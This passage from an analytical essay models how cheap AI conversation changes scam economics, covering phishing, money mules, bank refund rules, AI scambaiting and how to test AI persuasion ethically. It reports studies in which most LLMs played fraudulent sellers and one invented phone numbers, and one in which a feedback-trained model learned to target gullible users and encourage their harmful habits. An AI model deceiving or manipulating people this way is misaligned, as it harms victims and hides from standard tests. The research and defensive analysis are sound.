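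| $20 | Everyone | 1,000 | 999,000 | −$18.0 million |
| $20 | The most profitable selection | 360 | 15,000 | $0.4 million |
| $0.20 | Everyone | 1,000 | 999,000 | $1.8 million |
| $0.20 | The most profitable selection | 985 | 642,000 | $1.8 million |

In the model, cheaper conversation raises the number of victims from about 360 to nearly 1,000, even though nobody becomes easier to persuade. The additional 600 or so were always willing to pay, but finding them used to cost too much. Scammers would also have less need for a story that puts off doubters, so the model suggests that opening messages will become more believable.

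Low costs also make it easier to start scamming. Suppose one in 1,000 pursuits succeeds. Herley calculates that a scammer who has $10,000 and spends $20 per pursuit has about a 60% chance of running out of money before finding a victim. At 20 cents, the same budget pays for 50,000 pursuits, and the chance of finding nobody is practically zero.

For some scams, a conversation already costs much less than 20 cents. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten LLMs play an online seller who offers free patio furniture and asks for a delivery fee in advance. The 1,200 conversations cost $18.12, or 1.5 cents each, including the LLMs that played the buyers. With a $35 fee, a scam at that cost per conversation would break even if about one buyer in 2,300 paid. If a human scammer spent 50 cents' worth of time on each buyer, about one in 70 would have to pay.

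The buyers paid in 61% of conversations, but they were LLMs instructed to want the furniture, so this figure doesn't show how often people would pay. The successful scams were also short, typically ending by the third turn. A romance scam takes weeks, and insiders in scam compounds said forced labour was still cheaper than AI for that work. Not every model will help with a scam. Grok 4.7 refused in all 120 of its conversations, and Claude Opus 5.5 agreed in 88 of its 120 that the buyer could pay on delivery. But seven of the ten models got money in advance in at least 65% of their conversations.

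*AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath, 2024) estimates that automating every stage of phishing with LLMs cuts its cost by more than 95%. In the example, a 95% cut would lower the cost of a failed pursuit from $20 to $1, low enough to make pursuing everyone profitable.

### A campaign of one million emails

AI may also make messages more convincing. Suppose a scammer reaches a million inboxes with a phishing email, and 2% of the people who click lose money.

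| Click rate | Share of clickers who lose money | Victims |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2% | 800 |
| 10% | 2% | 2,000 |
| 10% | 2% of the first 40,000 and 1% of the other 60,000 | 1,400 |

The click rates are close to those that Czybik and colleagues published for generic and AI-personalised emails. Their experiment stopped at the click, so the 2% rate is an assumption. The 1% rate for the additional clickers is also an assumption, set lower because they may be warier.

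The result also depends on which click rates are used. Among comparable people in the same experiment, the rates were 5.9% and 10.4%. Those would give 1,180 and 2,080 victims if all clickers were equally likely to pay, or 1,180 and 1,630 if the additional clickers paid half as often. The experiment is therefore compatible with an increase in victims of 38% to 150%, depending on which click rates are compared and how often the additional clickers pay.

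At three cents an email, personalising the whole campaign would cost $30,000. Even if this produced only 600 more victims, the scammer would spend $50 for each extra victim, a tenth of the median loss in Gallup's survey. But this assumes that every email gets past the filters and that the scammer can collect from everyone who falls for it.

### Crowded attention and filters

If AI makes conversation cheap for one scammer, it will do the same for others, who will compete for the same victims. Suppose ten scammers each pursue the same million people at 20 cents per failed pursuit, and each viable person pays only one of them. Each scammer gets about 100 victims, earns $200,000 and spends almost exactly that much, so the profit disappears, but there are still 1,000 victims in total. Competition would reduce harm only if some scammers gave up, or if the volume of messages led people to ignore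 scams they would otherwise have answered. There is little direct evidence on whether competition reduces harm.

Filters can stop a message before anyone sees it. They blocked nearly all the pharmacy spam sent to Gmail in 2008, but a commercial filter flagged only one of almost 4,000 emails from the TU Braunschweig experiment. Email is also a minor route for many scams. UK Finance (2026), the trade body for British banks, reports that in 2025 only 1% of cases in which scammers tricked people into sending money began with an email, while 66% began online and 17% by phone or text. Good filters may be one reason email's share is so low.

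Scammers on social media and marketplaces need accounts that the platform hasn't banned, and conversational skill doesn't provide them. Squire points out that a real furniture scam would need a listing and an account that survive moderation. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists access to delivery infrastructure as a constraint on automated fraud, along with slow responses and unrealistic personas.

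### Getting the money out

A scammer also has to collect the money without being traced. Florêncio and Herley (2010), in *Phishing and Money Mules*, argue that this is the main bottleneck in online fraud. A thief with a stolen password can transfer money out of an account, but the bank can usually reverse the transfer. Thieves therefore send the money to a "mule", who forwards it by an irreversible method. The mule is often someone who thinks they have a legitimate job, and bears the loss when the bank reverses the first transfer. *Is Everything We Know About Password Stealing Wrong?* concludes that stealing more passwords would not help thieves who lack mules.

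In most scams, victims send the money themselves, which makes the payment harder to reverse. But a scammer paid by bank transfer needs an account to receive the money, and an account in their own name would identify them. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) argues that each additional account for cashing out needs its own investment and doesn't get cheaper with scale.

Suppose the scammer behind the million emails can receive only 500 payments through mule accounts before banks close them. The campaign already produces 800 willing victims at a 4% click rate, so increasing the number of willing victims to 2,000 wouldn't add any payments, but it would let the scammer choose the ones with the most money. When accounts are scarce, cheaper deception may increase the average loss more than the number of victims.

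Discussions among criminals also suggest that AI has helped less with money laundering than with other steps. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, searched 373,024 posts and comments from fraud communities on Dread, a darknet forum, for words related to AI. The words appeared in 1.04% of the material in the hacking community but only 0.04% of that on money laundering, or five mentions. Posts about laundering also got more replies on average than those about any other stage, perhaps because laundering is complicated. But people can use AI without discussing it, and much of the forum deals with stolen cards rather than scams that rely on conversation.

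Scammers can avoid some of these limits by asking for cryptocurrency, which doesn't require a mule's bank account and is hard to recover. Complaints that mention cryptocurrency already account for more than half of the losses reported to the FBI.

### Bank checks and refunds

Since October 2024, UK banks and other payment firms have had to refund most people tricked by scammers into making a domestic transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost. They recovered only 16% of the value of refundable claims and paid the rest themselves. Because refunds don't take money away from scammers, the rules can reduce scams only by giving firms a reason to stop payments and close mule accounts.

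The rules seem to have had some success. According to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, the value of scams was about 21% lower in the first year of the rules than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Firms had improved their monitoring of incoming payments, added warnings and set up specialist teams to talk to customers who were about to pay. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by 23% at most.

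This pattern suggests the rules helped, because the firms with the most to lose improved the most. But unusually high rates often fall without intervention, and the rules applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group.

UK Finance, by contrast, reports that losses rose 19% to £576.4 million in 2025. It explains that it counts scams when firms close the claim, whereas Frontier Economics counts them when the victim pays. UK Finance also includes business and international payments. To compare periods fairly, Frontier Economics counted only scams that victims reported within six months, which leaves out many investment and romance scams. Cheap AI conversation might help scammers most with those types, so the 21% fall is weak evidence about whether bank checks can contain them.

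Some scammers probably changed their methods. Losses from international payments, which the refund rules don't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rules caused all of that increase, it would offset about half of the £73 million reduction. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges also grew, from about £59 million to £153 million. However, they were already rising before the rules began, and many of them are included in the main total.

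Refunds could also make customers careless, which would increase the number of viable targets. Frontier Economics found no sign of this, and firms rejected only about 3% of claims for lack of care. In a survey by the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), victims who got refunds said they felt more vigilant, according to FF News' *International Fraud Awareness Week*. But only 24% of consumers knew about the refund rules, so most had no reason to change their behaviour. People may become less careful as awareness grows, since victims got back 88% of the losses covered by the rules (PSR, 2026).

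In Herley's model, a viable person becomes non-viable if a bank stops their payment. If each failed pursuit cost 20 cents, banks in the earlier example would have to stop about nine in ten payments to make pursuing everyone unprofitable. Stopping half of the payments would still halve the number of victims, though pursuing everyone would remain profitable.

### Growing public suspicion

People may also learn to recognise common scams. UK losses to scammers who pose as banks, the police or other organisations fell by 12% in 2025, and cases fell by 11%. FF News (2025) reports that education campaigns contributed to a similar fall in the first half of the year. Bank checks could also explain the fall, and experiments with workplace training have found only small benefits. Meanwhile, losses rose by 23% for romance scams and 40% for investment scams. Scammers may be moving to stories that people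 suspect less, although some of these losses come from older scams that victims were slow to report.

LLMs could make it easier for scammers to adapt to people's suspicions. The wariest buyers in Squire's test wanted evidence that the seller was a real, traceable person. One model, Kimi K3, invented a phone number in 16 of these conversations, and the buyer paid every time. The buyers were told in their instructions that a phone number would be reassuring, so real people might well be harder to convince. But a scammer can easily invent such details, so asking for them is a weak defence. Refusing to pay before seeing the item is a defence that works however convincing the seller is.

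### AI that poses as victims

Herley also suggested reducing scammers' profits by giving them plausible targets who will never pay. LLMs can now play these fake victims. *Victim as a Service* (2025) describes a system for studying scammers' methods that places invented people online and has an LLM chat with the scammers who contact them.

Wasting scammers' time is a much less effective defence when AI makes conversation cheap. In the earlier example, a scammer who loses $20 on each failed pursuit and picks targets carefully makes a profit of about $420,000. About 21,000 fake victims, or roughly two for every 100 real people, could wipe out that profit if the scammer pursued them all. If each failed pursuit cost 20 cents, it would take more than nine million, or nine for every real person.

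Fake victims can also get scammers to reveal their mule accounts, which banks can then close. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) simulated AI scammers that try to work out whether each target is real. Scamming became unprofitable when fake victims made up about 55 to 60% of the targets contacted. Defenders would struggle to reach such a high share, and even that might not be enough, because the simulation assumes that each turn of conversation with a fake victim costs the scammer a twentieth of what a real victim pays. That is far more than LLMs cost in Squire's test.

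The simulated scammers ran out of mule accounts in all 16 campaigns, even when they worked faster or at lower cost. This result follows largely from the assumptions, because the scammers started with 50 accounts and couldn't replace them, while the defenders had 1,000 fake identities. The scammers could delay running out by contacting more people. When the same number of fake victims was spread over eight times as many contacts, the scammers had almost four times as many conversations before their accounts ran out.

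An earlier trial with real scammers, which Satyam and colleagues used to set up their model, provides some evidence that fake victims can obtain these details. About 32% of the conversations that had developed far enough revealed payment information. How much this would reduce losses depends on how quickly banks act on the information and how easily scammers find new mules.

Heiding and colleagues argue that AI favours attackers in phishing because nobody can update the human brain like software. This argument is strong for the moment when a person decides whether to trust a message, but it applies less to the payment. Banks can update their systems, and blocking a known mule account works however persuasive the scammer was. LLMs can also help screen messages, though test results have varied widely between models.

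Scammers can also adapt to bank checks. Some already coach victims on what to tell a bank employee, and an LLM could coach thousands of victims at once, giving them an answer to each new question from the bank within seconds. Checks on the account receiving the money would be harder to defeat this way than checks that rely on the customer's answers.

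## Arguments about how persuasive an AI system could become

When AI makes conversations with targets cheaper, scammers can find more of the people who would have paid a human scammer. A much more persuasive system could also get money from people who would have turned a human scammer down. In 2024, a commenter on an online forum asked whether, if a human scammer succeeds 2% of the time, a far more capable system would succeed 3% or 30% of the time.

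Experiments so far point to the low end, though none measured payments. Personalised AI emails got about 1.8 times as many clicks as generic ones, and 2.5 times as many volunteers installed the AI's app as the human's. If payments rose by the same factors, a 2% payment rate would become 4 or 5%. The systems tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the dispute is mainly about what later systems could do.

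People who argue about this often run together three claims:

- AI raises the average success rate across many targets.
- AI succeeds almost every time against one chosen person, such as a company's finance director.
- AI persuades people even when they know they are talking to an AI.

Each could be true without the others. A system that raised the average success rate from 2% to 4% would still fail with 96% of people. One that needed months of work to win over a single finance director would hardly affect the average. A perfect imitation of someone's daughter could stop working once the target learned it was a machine.

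Confusion also arises because some people use "superhuman persuasion" only for skill with words, while others include bribery and blackmail. An AI system that could offer someone a million dollars might get them to comply without being unusually skilled with words.

### The case for a large rise

Some salespeople, politicians and cult leaders are extraordinarily persuasive, but only to some people. Perhaps almost everyone could be persuaded by at least one such person. If so, an AI system that could play all of those roles, and choose the right one for each target, would be more persuasive than any single human.

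How much an AI system would gain by combining the skills of many persuaders depends on whether those persuaders succeed with different people. Suppose 50 scammers each fool 2% of the population. If they all fool the same 2%, a system that combines their skills still fools only 2%. If each fools a random 2%, the 50 scammers together fool 64% of people.

Evidence from phishing suggests that many varied attempts can deceive a large share of people, while evidence from money scams suggests that most people resist them. At UC San Diego Health, the average test email fooled 12.7% of staff, but 56% clicked on at least one over eight months, so different emails caught different people. American adults notice hundreds of scam attempts a year, with many different stories, and only about 6% lose money. But most of those attempts are crude, and 50 skilled ones might deceive many more people.

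Historical examples may also overstate the power of individual charisma. *Levels of superpersuasion*, a forum post that ranks possible persuaders from "subhuman" to complete control of behaviour, argues that famous persuaders owed much to their circumstances. Rasputin, for example, gained influence over a Russian imperial couple who were isolated and desperate to help their sick son. The post puts the limit of what is plausible at roughly a system that is as persuasive as history's most charismatic leaders and can tailor its message to huge numbers of people.

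Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human experts and found little sign that any of the people were exceptionally persuasive. Within each group of humans, the standard deviation of individual ability was only about 0.7 points on the 100-point opinion scale. The best individual, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. But people have little chance to use charisma in a short text chat about politics with a stranger.

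Another argument for a large rise is that an AI could study everything a target has posted online and tell them exactly what they want to hear. Akbulut and colleagues note that some studies of personalised persuasion find a significant benefit and others only a small one. *Levels of superpersuasion* doubts that tailoring a message to each individual would work much better than tailoring it to about 100 types of people. That doubt is reasonable for political arguments but less so for scams. The caller who claimed to have found a woman's missing cat had to know that her cat was missing, which no general profile would include.

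An AI could also practise on millions of people. Reading text teaches a model what people tend to say, but not necessarily how to make a particular person act, so it might need a great deal of practice with real people. Scammers know who paid, which gives them a clear measure of success to train on, but payments are rare, so learning is slow. If one script gets money from 0.10% of targets and another from 0.12%, telling them apart reliably would take about 430,000 targets per script. Telling apart reply rates of 10% and 12%, the same proportional difference, would take only about 3,800 per script. An AI would therefore learn how to get replies much sooner than how to get payments.

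A system can practise faster on simulated people than on real ones, but it may learn tricks that work only on the simulated people. In the 2025 political experiments, training on real conversations added 2.3 points to a chatbot's effect, a useful gain but far less than a fifteenfold rise.

AI's other advantages are that it never tires and can use voice and video. Stamina probably matters most in romance scams, which take weeks of attention. Video may add little when the aim is to change an opinion, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research that found it only slightly more persuasive than text in political messaging. Video matters more for impersonation, as the fake video call at Arup showed.

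Some people who take all these arguments seriously still expect AI to become more persuasive gradually, while defences also improve. Even a gradual increase could be expensive. If AI made every scam 30% more likely to succeed and nothing else changed, the 2% would become only 2.6%, but yearly US losses, which Gallup estimates at 68 billion dollars, would grow by about 20 billion.

### The case for a low ceiling

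The Knight First Amendment Institute's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. It argues that humans are already close to the limit of what is possible. The essay allows for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience, but that weakness may matter more in a scam that takes weeks.

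AI has since beaten elite debaters and professional canvassers, so humans were not at the limit for persuasion in general. The prediction about self-interest is still open, because the people being persuaded in those contests had almost nothing to lose. In the quiz where Claude steered people towards wrong answers, those answers did cost them money, but the human persuaders it beat were ordinary online workers.

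In *Not Born Yesterday*, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier gives a more general reason to expect a low ceiling on AI persuasion. He argues that believing whatever others say would be very harmful, so people guard against it by checking whether a message fits what they already know, whether the arguments are good, and whether the speaker seems competent and well-meaning. By default, they reject messages that don't fit their existing views or plans. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* accepts that people are vigilant in this way, but finds Mercier much less convincing when he concludes that deception is therefore rare and mostly unsuccessful.

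This vigilance explains why most unsolicited pitches fail, but it gives less protection against a pitch that fits people's plans or seems to come from an authority they trust. In the interview *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, Mercier says that people do change their minds when they get a good argument based on facts or on an authority they trust. Scammers can often imitate such an authority, for example by posing as a bank, or offer something that fits the target's existing plans, as a fake recruiter does with a job seeker.

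People also need a way to check an AI's claims. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss difficult questions about science, logic and probability with an LLM that argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the always-right LLM 67% of the time and the always-wrong one only 21%. Without that feedback, the always-wrong LLM persuaded them 48% of the time, no less often than the always-right one (38%).

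The questions were hard enough that people who answered them without help did no better than chance, and a wrong answer had little consequence for them. Most people know far more about their own relatives and bank accounts. Still, the experiment shows why independent checks matter. In a fake investment, the scammer controls the feedback through invented profits and small early payouts. Calling the bank on the number printed on the card gives the victim feedback that the scammer doesn't control, however well the scam is written.

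Many people never engage, which further limits how many a system could persuade. If only 5% of targets reply, a system that persuaded all of them would succeed with at most 5% of the people it contacted. To reach 30%, it would need at least six times as many replies. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that in digital media, the number of people who see a message varies far more than how persuasive it is. They also doubt that people would readily have such long conversations without being paid.

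A scammer can partly get around this by choosing whom to pursue. People who have just posted a CV or asked about an investment are much more likely to reply than people chosen at random. Targeting them raises the success rate per person contacted but leaves fewer people to contact.

There may also be limits to how much persuasiveness extra capability adds. AI's lead over human experts came largely from how much text it produced, and a target's reading speed is limited. Bocconi University reports on a study in which small models were already as persuasive as humans in single messages. But the researchers had not trained those models to persuade, and they expect personalisation or longer conversations could shift the limits.

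### Whether persuasive messages are hard to find

Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, offers a mathematical reason why persuasion takes so much effort. In this model, a persuader has a collection of facts and chooses which ones to disclose. The problem is to decide whether there is a selection *R* that raises the listener's belief in a claim *E* to at least some threshold *p*:

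P(*E* | *R*) ≥ *p*

With *N* facts there are 2ᴺ possible selections, so 40 facts allow about a trillion. Judging each fact separately isn't enough, because one fact can change what another means. A real office address makes an investment firm look sounder, unless the listener also hears that ten failed firms used the same address.

Wojtowicz concludes that the problem is "NP-complete". This means that a proposed selection is quick to check, but no known method can quickly find a working one in every case. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

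The published proof has a gap. Wojtowicz translates a puzzle known to be hard into a persuasion problem, but the resulting problems are easy to solve because disclosing every fact always works at least as well as disclosing only some. The conclusion still holds when the threshold is below complete certainty, because a different hard puzzle, called set cover, can replace the first. In that version, each fact removes some of the listener's doubts but also slightly weakens the claim, so the persuader has to remove all the doubts with as few facts as possible.

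This result does little to limit scams. It concerns the hardest cases, and Wojtowicz acknowledges that cherry-picking is often easy. For example, a fund that loses money in most months can advertise only the good ones. Scammers can also invent facts, and they can test messages on real people instead of working out the best one in advance. Human scammers face the same difficulty, so a system that can search through more options may even have an advantage.

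The result also suggests that people are vulnerable to a well-prepared story because following it is much easier than working out which missing facts would discredit it.

### Near-certain success against one person

*Levels of superpersuasion* quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who is confident that no intelligence could find ten words that would make him kill himself: "Words don't work that way." The post adds that even a superhuman chess program would lose to a mediocre player with only half its pieces. Similarly, an AI that can only send text has limited information about its target and few ways to affect them.

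Paying a false invoice is a much smaller request than Caplan's example, and a scammer isn't limited to ten words. But no experiment has tested whether an AI can reliably get a particular person to do something that would leave them worse off. In the contest with human experts, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. That is a large advantage, but about half of the people who talked to the AI didn't change sides, even though they had nothing to lose by doing so.

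Persistence could make up for a low success rate. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 90 attempts would give a 99% chance that at least one succeeded. In practice, a person who recognises one attempt becomes warier or blocks the sender. An AI could return under a new identity each time, but the target might still recognise a similar request.

Organisations are easier targets than individuals because an attacker only has to fool one of hundreds of employees. The hackers who stole $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026, for example, spent months deceiving staff with a tampered software tool and a fake job interview. An attacker may therefore be almost certain to succeed against a large company just by patiently making many ordinary attempts, even if no single employee is easy to fool.

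### When people know they are talking to an AI

In most experiments, knowing that a persuader is an AI makes little difference to how persuasive people find it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. The chatbot behaved the same way with everyone, but participants received different information about it.

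| What people saw | Rise in support, in points |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| A prominent label saying it was AI | 13.1 |
| The label, plus the chatbot's persuasive aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label added little information, since at least 98% of people who saw no label also recognised the chatbot as AI. When people learned what the chatbot was trying to do, its effect on them halved. The researchers chose policies on which people had previously been easy to persuade, so the effects may be smaller on other subjects.

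*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects (2025)* reports a similar result for written messages. Among 1,601 Americans, AI-written arguments shifted views on policies by 9.7 points on average, and the shift did not differ significantly between arguments labeled as written by an AI and those labeled as written by a human expert.

Other studies are less consistent. *Persuasion with Large Language Models (2024)*, a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people were more willing to act on an LLM's legal advice than on a lawyer's, but only if they didn't know the source. In the hard-question experiments, by contrast, Jones and colleagues found that people followed LLM advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

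In a scam, the effect of learning that AI is involved depends on the scammer's story. Learning that the caller is a machine ruins a scam that relies on a cloned voice, but a fake investment service can openly advertise an AI adviser, and some customers may trust it more for that reason. A warning about the sender's aim should help in both cases, but it would have to come from a bank, a platform or a relative, since the scammer won't provide one. People would presumably react much more strongly to a warning that a chatbot is trying to steal from them than to a warning that it is campaigning for a policy.

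### A small average gain can hide a large gain for a few people

A single figure, whether 3% or 30%, may not apply to everyone. For example, a scammer might approach 10,000 people, of whom 200 are unusually susceptible, and AI might improve the scammer's results only with those 200.

| Group | People | Victims of the human scammer | Victims with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible | 200 | 40 (20%) | 140 (70%) |
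| Everyone else | 9,800 | 160 (1.6%) | 160 (1.6%) |
| All | 10,000 | 200 (2%) | 300 (3%) |

The average rises by only one percentage point, but the risk to a susceptible person more than triples. If the AI can identify those 200 people and approaches only them, its success rate is 70%, compared with 3% if it approaches everyone.

An AI can learn this kind of targeting without being told to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small open model to get good ratings from simulated users, some of whom described problems such as drug use. Even when only 2% of the users were gullible enough to reward bad advice, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful habits, while still treating the others appropriately. The manipulative models often scored no worse than before training on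 standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

Real people would be harder to sort than the study's users, which were other LLMs given backgrounds with deliberate signs of gullibility or independence. But workers in romance-baiting compounds already sort targets by asking about their lives and finances. An AI could ask the same questions of far more people and compare the answers with those of past victims.

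It is unclear how concentrated the effect would be in practice. In the political experiments, AI's lead over humans was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 groups that Hackenburg and colleagues compared, and in those 45 it ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points. The average therefore doesn't seem to come from a small minority, at least when people are grouped by demographic, political and psychological traits. Losing money to scams may be more concentrated. Of the 24% of Americans who told Gallup they had ever lost money to a scam, about two in five had lost it more than once. Some of them may be unusually easy to persuade, but scammers also return to people who have already paid.

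## What it would take to measure AI's effect on scam success

To find out whether AI would raise a scam's success rate from 2% to 3% or to 30%, researchers could randomly assign people to receive a scam attempt made with or without AI, then count how many in each group tried to pay. Existing tests measure only clicks, app installations or changes of opinion, and many lack a fair comparison. Czybik and colleagues checked ten studies of AI-written phishing, including their own, for four features: personalised emails, a large number of recipients, a comparison with generic emails written by humans, and a comparison with personalised emails written by humans. Only their own study had all four, and it measured only clicks.

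### What a sound experiment would compare

Uplift depends on the alternative, so a sound experiment needs several versions of the same scam.

| Who runs the scam | What it represents |
|---|---|
| Nobody (a stock template) | What a criminal can do with almost no effort |
| A skilled human | The best result without AI |
| A skilled human who uses AI | What many workers in scam compounds already do |
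| AI alone | Full automation |

Comparing the two human versions would show what a tool like ChatGPT adds for an existing gang, and comparing the human and AI alone would show how the gang's success rate would change if AI replaced its staff.

All four versions should use the same stories, and the experiment needs many of them. At UC San Diego Health, click rates ranged from 1.8% to 30.8% depending on the story alone, so a result based on one story might not hold for any other.

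The recipients should be a random sample of the public. University staff, users of phishing training and people who answer adverts for studies differ from the people scammers usually reach. A public sample would also include people who have little personal information online, for whom personalisation may not work at all.

Researchers should record whether each message is delivered, gets a reply, gains the recipient's trust and leads to an attempted payment. They should send half of the messages through ordinary spam filters to measure what a criminal would achieve, and put the rest straight into the inbox to measure how people react to the message.

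Each new generation of models needs a new test with new participants, because people who have just learned that a message was fake will be warier next time. The template and the human-written messages should stay the same in every round. If the AI messages' success rate then rises while the rates for the template and human-written messages hold steady, the models have probably improved. If all the rates fall, the public has probably become more careful.

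Because AI models may refuse to help with scams, an experiment would need to test two versions of a model. A version that almost never refuses would measure what the model can do, and the public version would measure what an ordinary criminal can get from it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for testing its models for severe risks, calls for tests on the first kind.

### How many people the experiment would need

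Sample sizes usually follow two conventions. A 5% significance level means that if two methods worked equally well, chance would produce a "significant" difference in one experiment out of 20. A power of 80% means that if there is a real difference of the assumed size, the experiment will detect it four times out of five. With success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of people needed in each group is about:

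*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For click rates of 4% and 10%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0384 + 0.09) / 0.0036, or about 280 people per group.

| What the experiment compares | Rates | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 4% and 10% | 280 |
| Clicks, at the rates for comparable staff at TU Braunschweig | 5.9% and 10.4% | 580 |
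| Clicks, if a filter stops nine in ten of all the emails | 0.4% and 1% | 3,000 |
| Payments, if AI doubles them | 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |
| Payments, if AI raises them by 30% | 0.1% and 0.13% | 200,000 |
| Payments per scam call, if AI doubles them | 1 and 2 in 15,000 | 353,000 |

These figures are for one comparison between two groups. Four versions of a scam allow six such comparisons, and if all four worked equally well, the chance of at least one false significant result would be about one in five. To reduce this risk, researchers can name one main comparison in advance or use a stricter significance level. The stricter level would require about 50% more people per group.

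For a study of long conversations, the number of people researchers must contact depends on how many keep chatting. In the week-long chats, 46% of volunteers installed the AI's app and 18% installed the human's. An experiment with separate groups could detect that difference with only 40 people in each, if everyone took part. But if 10 of every 10,000 strangers kept chatting for a week, researchers would have to contact 40,000 people per group to get those 40.

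A fair comparison counts everyone contacted, including those who never replied. Comparing only the people who stayed could undo the random assignment, because an AI and a human may keep different kinds of people talking. Counting everyone lowers the success rates to 0.046% and 0.018%, so each group needs about 64,000 people.

Sending enough messages is feasible. Hoxhunt sent 70,000 AI-written emails in a single round, more than the 47,000 people needed to detect a doubling of the payment rate from 0.1% to 0.2%. The difficulty is that measuring payments requires some recipients to actually send money.

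When scams rarely succeed, the number of victims needed to detect an effect barely depends on the base rate. If AI doubles a small success rate *p*, the formula gives about 23.5 / *p* people per group. The group without AI would have about 23.5 victims on average and the AI group 47, or about 70 in total, whether the base rate is one in 1,000 or one in 15,000. Detecting a 30% rise would take about 460 victims. An experiment that measured real losses would therefore have to plan for dozens or hundreds of people to be defrauded, which no ethics board should accept.

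### Deception, consent and harmless stand-ins for payment

Akbulut and colleagues say that causing real harm in an experiment isn't defensible, so their participants risked only small bonuses. Afterwards, everyone watched a video, read an explanation and had to take a quiz to check that they had understood it. These are good minimum standards for a scam experiment, but risking a small bonus is a poor substitute for risking savings.

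A closer stand-in would be a payment page that looks real, records that someone pressed "confirm", and then reveals the test without storing any card details. This would measure the decision to pay without taking the participant's money. It would miss what happens next at the bank, unless a bank agreed to treat the attempt as a real transfer and log whether its checks would have stopped it.

Researchers could also give participants, say, $50 weeks before the scam attempt. By then, participants might think of the money as their own more than they would a new bonus. The researchers would return anything participants lost.

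It is harder to get people's consent and still keep the test realistic. People who know that a test is coming behave differently, and those who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse. Czybik and colleagues worked with the university's administration, security team and data protection office, and the university warned staff a week before the first email.

One compromise is to ask people to agree to receive a few simulated scams at some point in the next year, then wait a random number of months before sending the first. If people tested after nine months fall for it more often than those tested after one, the difference roughly indicates how much expecting a test had lowered the rate. This design still can't correct for bias caused by some people declining to take part.

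Testing people without their consent can provoke a backlash. In late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. In some comments, the AI posed as a sexual assault survivor or a trauma counsellor. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and the university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to follow the platform's rules and inform participants as far as possible. After the moderators disclosed the experiment in April 2025, users were angry, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

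The researchers argued that the test would be realistic only if people didn't know about it. Knowing could have changed the results, but that doesn't justify the method. The forum's users had come to discuss their sincere opinions, and nobody responsible for the forum had given permission. An employer that sends its own staff fake phishing messages at least has a duty to protect them and can explain the test afterwards. A scam experiment on the public has no employer to give permission, so the participants would have to agree beforehand.

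Some simulated scams would distress participants even if they had consented to the study. A fake call about a jailed son could terrify a parent, and the son would also have to agree to the use of his voice. Researchers could instead use a milder story, such as a relative who has lost a wallet and needs a small transfer, and reveal the test as soon as the person agrees or refuses, though the results would be less applicable to scams that rely on panic. King writes that Google is still exploring how to test manipulation ethically when the stakes are higher, and that it plans to study audio, video and AI agents next.

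### Simulated victims as a substitute

Using LLMs to play the victims avoids most of these problems. Nobody is distressed or loses money, a thousand conversations can cost less than 20 dollars, and researchers can repeat the test on the day a model comes out. Simulations work well for testing whether a model will agree to run a scam and whether it loses track of its story, and for choosing which of several hundred scripts to test on people.

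Tests with simulated users are much less suited to estimating success rates. Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their mind, and that these tests are only as reliable as the simulation. An LLM told to act like a cautious retiree has no savings to lose and no family to call for advice. In the furniture scam test, a small change to the simulated buyers' instructions could have changed the payment rate a lot.

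A simulation could still give the right ratio between AI and human scammers' success rates if it overstated both by the same factor. But LLMs playing victims may be more easily persuaded by LLM-written text than people are, which would exaggerate AI's advantage. Newer models may also play more sceptical victims, so researchers who upgraded the victim and the scammer together couldn't tell which upgrade had changed the result.

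Comparing simulations with real people's behavior would show how far to trust the simulations. For example, researchers could give simulated hospital staff the same test emails that UC San Diego Health sent and see whether they click on the vacation email far more often than on the Outlook one. The check should use unpublished emails, because the LLM may have learned published results in training. A simulation that correctly ranked new emails by how often people click on them would help researchers choose which ones to test on people, even if its click rates were wrong.

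### Better records of real scams

Scammers already cause the losses that researchers can't, so good records could provide evidence that experiments can't. The most important missing figure is the share of attempts that use AI. If AI features in a share *s* of successful scams and a share *a* of all attempts, the success rate of AI-assisted attempts relative to the rest is:

[*s* / (1 − *s*)] ÷ [*a* / (1 − *a*)]

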